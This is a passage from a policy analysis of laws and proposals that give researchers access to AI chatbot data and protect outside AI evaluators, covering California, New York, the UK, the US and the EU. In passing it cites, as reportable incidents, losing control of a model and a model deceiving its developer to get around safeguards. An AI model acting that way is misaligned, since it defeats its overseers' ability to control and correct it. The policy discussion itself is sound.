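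Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's public records law does not cover these reports, but the office will publish anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027. Large developers must also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, which the Digital Services Act does not cover.

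The threshold for an incident is high. For example, a developer must report losing control of a model if someone dies or is injured as a result. It must also report a model that deceives it to get around safeguards, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A chatbot that regularly gave bad advice about self-harm would probably not meet the definition.

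New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Like SB 53, the law gives the public access to some documents and the state confidential reports of incidents, and it has no procedure for universities to request more.

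### The UK's unused power

The UK has gone further than either state towards giving researchers access, but has not yet opened any data to them. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended the Online Safety Act to let a government minister require internet services to share information with researchers studying online safety, according to Clifford Chance's *What you need to know about the Data (Use and Access) Act* (2025). The power has been fully in force since 20 August 2025. The minister must first consult, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the main regulations, according to the text of the section, *Information for research about online safety matters*.

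The government said that a report by the regulator Ofcom, *Researchers' access to information from regulated online services*, would provide evidence for the design. A publicly funded taskforce led by the universities of Sheffield and Cambridge then spent a year examining the options. Its lead author describes the conclusions in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026), published in September. The taskforce recommends developing three routes together because each provides different data.

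Researchers could first get clearer guidance on scraping public pages, and later legal protection for doing so. People could also donate their own data, at first by downloading it and eventually through a continuous feed. For data that only companies hold, the taskforce wants an independent intermediary between researchers and platforms, with a legal mandate. Boutopoulou acknowledges that the government still has to settle the intermediary's governance, funding and technical design. No regulations appear to exist yet.

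The taskforce designed these routes for social media, and they would work differently for chatbots. Scraping would produce little, because most conversations are private. Donation is more promising, since a person can contribute a full chat history, including the long conversations in which safeguards may weaken. But donors choose to take part, and they may leave out their most painful conversations. They are also unlikely to include people who died or suffered a crisis. An intermediary could draw a random sample from the company's logs and release only the results.

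It is unclear how many chatbots the research power could cover. It applies to services regulated by the Online Safety Act, mainly search services and services where users share content with each other. A chatbot can qualify if it searches several websites or lets users share what it generates. A companion chatbot that does neither may not be covered. In February 2026 the government said it would extend duties on illegal content to all chatbots, but that would not automatically extend the research power to them.

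For services that do qualify, the UK could be more flexible than the EU. The UK power does not require a service to have 45 million monthly users, so the minister could cover a much smaller service with many vulnerable users. Project DISCO's *Researcher access under the Online Safety Act*, from a blog run by a technology trade association, criticises this breadth, warning that "online safety matters" could cover a great deal. It also describes the EU's implementation of similar rules as fraught. The EU's 49 applications without a known approval support that second point and are a reason to give an intermediary enough staff before it accepts requests.

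### US bills and protection for testers

In the United States, senators from both parties have reintroduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, according to Boutopoulou. Earlier versions would have required large platforms to supply data to projects approved by the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's university research. They would also have protected researchers from lawsuits for responsibly collecting public data. The bill has not become law.

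Those earlier versions defined a platform as a service where people mainly interact with content that other users post. That definition could cover Grok's public replies on X but would probably exclude a private chatbot. Extending the bill to chatbots would raise a stronger privacy objection, because people's conversations with an AI system can be more intimate than their posts. American courts might question whether the government can force a company to give researchers records of those conversations without the users' consent.

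Protecting outside researchers who test AI systems would be simpler, since it does not require companies to share any records. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue researchers who test their systems in good faith and follow rules on disclosing flaws. Developers would also agree not to close those researchers' accounts, or at least to give them an independent appeal. Hundreds of researchers and others signed a letter supporting the proposal.

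The main objection is that someone trying to misuse a model could claim to be a researcher. A company cannot easily tell from the prompts whether a person asking about nerve agents is testing the filter or wants the answer. Having a university or other independent body approve testers in advance would reduce this risk but could shut out freelance journalists and hobbyists, who sometimes find serious flaws.

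Governments have been slow to adopt legal protections for outside AI researchers. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to exempt research into AI bias and other harmful outputs from the ban on bypassing digital locks. It concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' terms and control over accounts, which an exemption would not change. In June 2025 an expert report commissioned by California's governor recommended safe harbours for outside evaluators, but SB 53 does not include them.

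Testing whether an AI system can produce child sexual abuse images may be a crime, even if the purpose is to prevent such images. The EU has addressed this narrow case in its ban on AI systems that generate such material, which applies from 2 December 2026 and includes an exception where national law provides a defence. According to the preamble, this can cover legitimate testing of whether a system complies with the ban. Testers still depend on their own country's criminal law, and the exception does not require any company to give them access.

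### An Article 40 for AI models

Under the AI Act, the nearest equivalent to researcher access is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market, including the models' chains of thought and the versions with the fewest safeguards. They must publish their criteria for selecting evaluators. Models that are no riskier than ones already shown to be safe are exempt.

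The code also contains a safe harbour, under which developers promise not to retaliate against evaluators who act responsibly and normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. As written, these terms give evaluators more freedom to publish than OpenAI's contracts do, and they cover models the public already uses.

However, signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. The developer chooses the evaluators, and a rejected researcher has no coordinator or court procedure to turn to like those under the Digital Services Act. The code provides for access to models but does not entitle evaluators to conversation logs or usage figures. The AI Office can check whether signatories keep their promises, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that break the underlying law.

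Some researchers want binding rules. *Research opportunities and challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, a 2025 commentary based on an 18-month pilot of Article 40, recommends that the EU close gaps in the law, most urgently for large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It also recommends simpler procedures and public funding for research infrastructure. The Commission does not appear to have proposed a law to close the gap for language models.

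Legislators could close the gap in two ways. They could extend the Digital Services Act to any AI assistant with enough users, whether or not it searches the web. This would settle the dispute over whether the Act covers ordinary chat in ChatGPT, and let researchers request logs and usage figures. Alternatively, they could include vetted researchers in the AI Act's existing rules for supervised access to weights and code. Researchers could then study dangerous capabilities or deception without linking them to a harm listed in the Digital Services Act. An auditor would need both changes to study both what a model can do and how often it does it.

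Companies would probably object that another access regime adds cost and security risks when the first has yet to deliver any data. The cost argument has political support, since the EU has just postponed much of the AI Act to reduce burdens on business. The security argument is much stronger for model weights than for usage totals. Supporters of a new regime could make their case when the Commission evaluates the Digital Services Act, which it must do by November 2027. By then, researchers may know whether OpenAI accepts requests for data about conversations without a web search.
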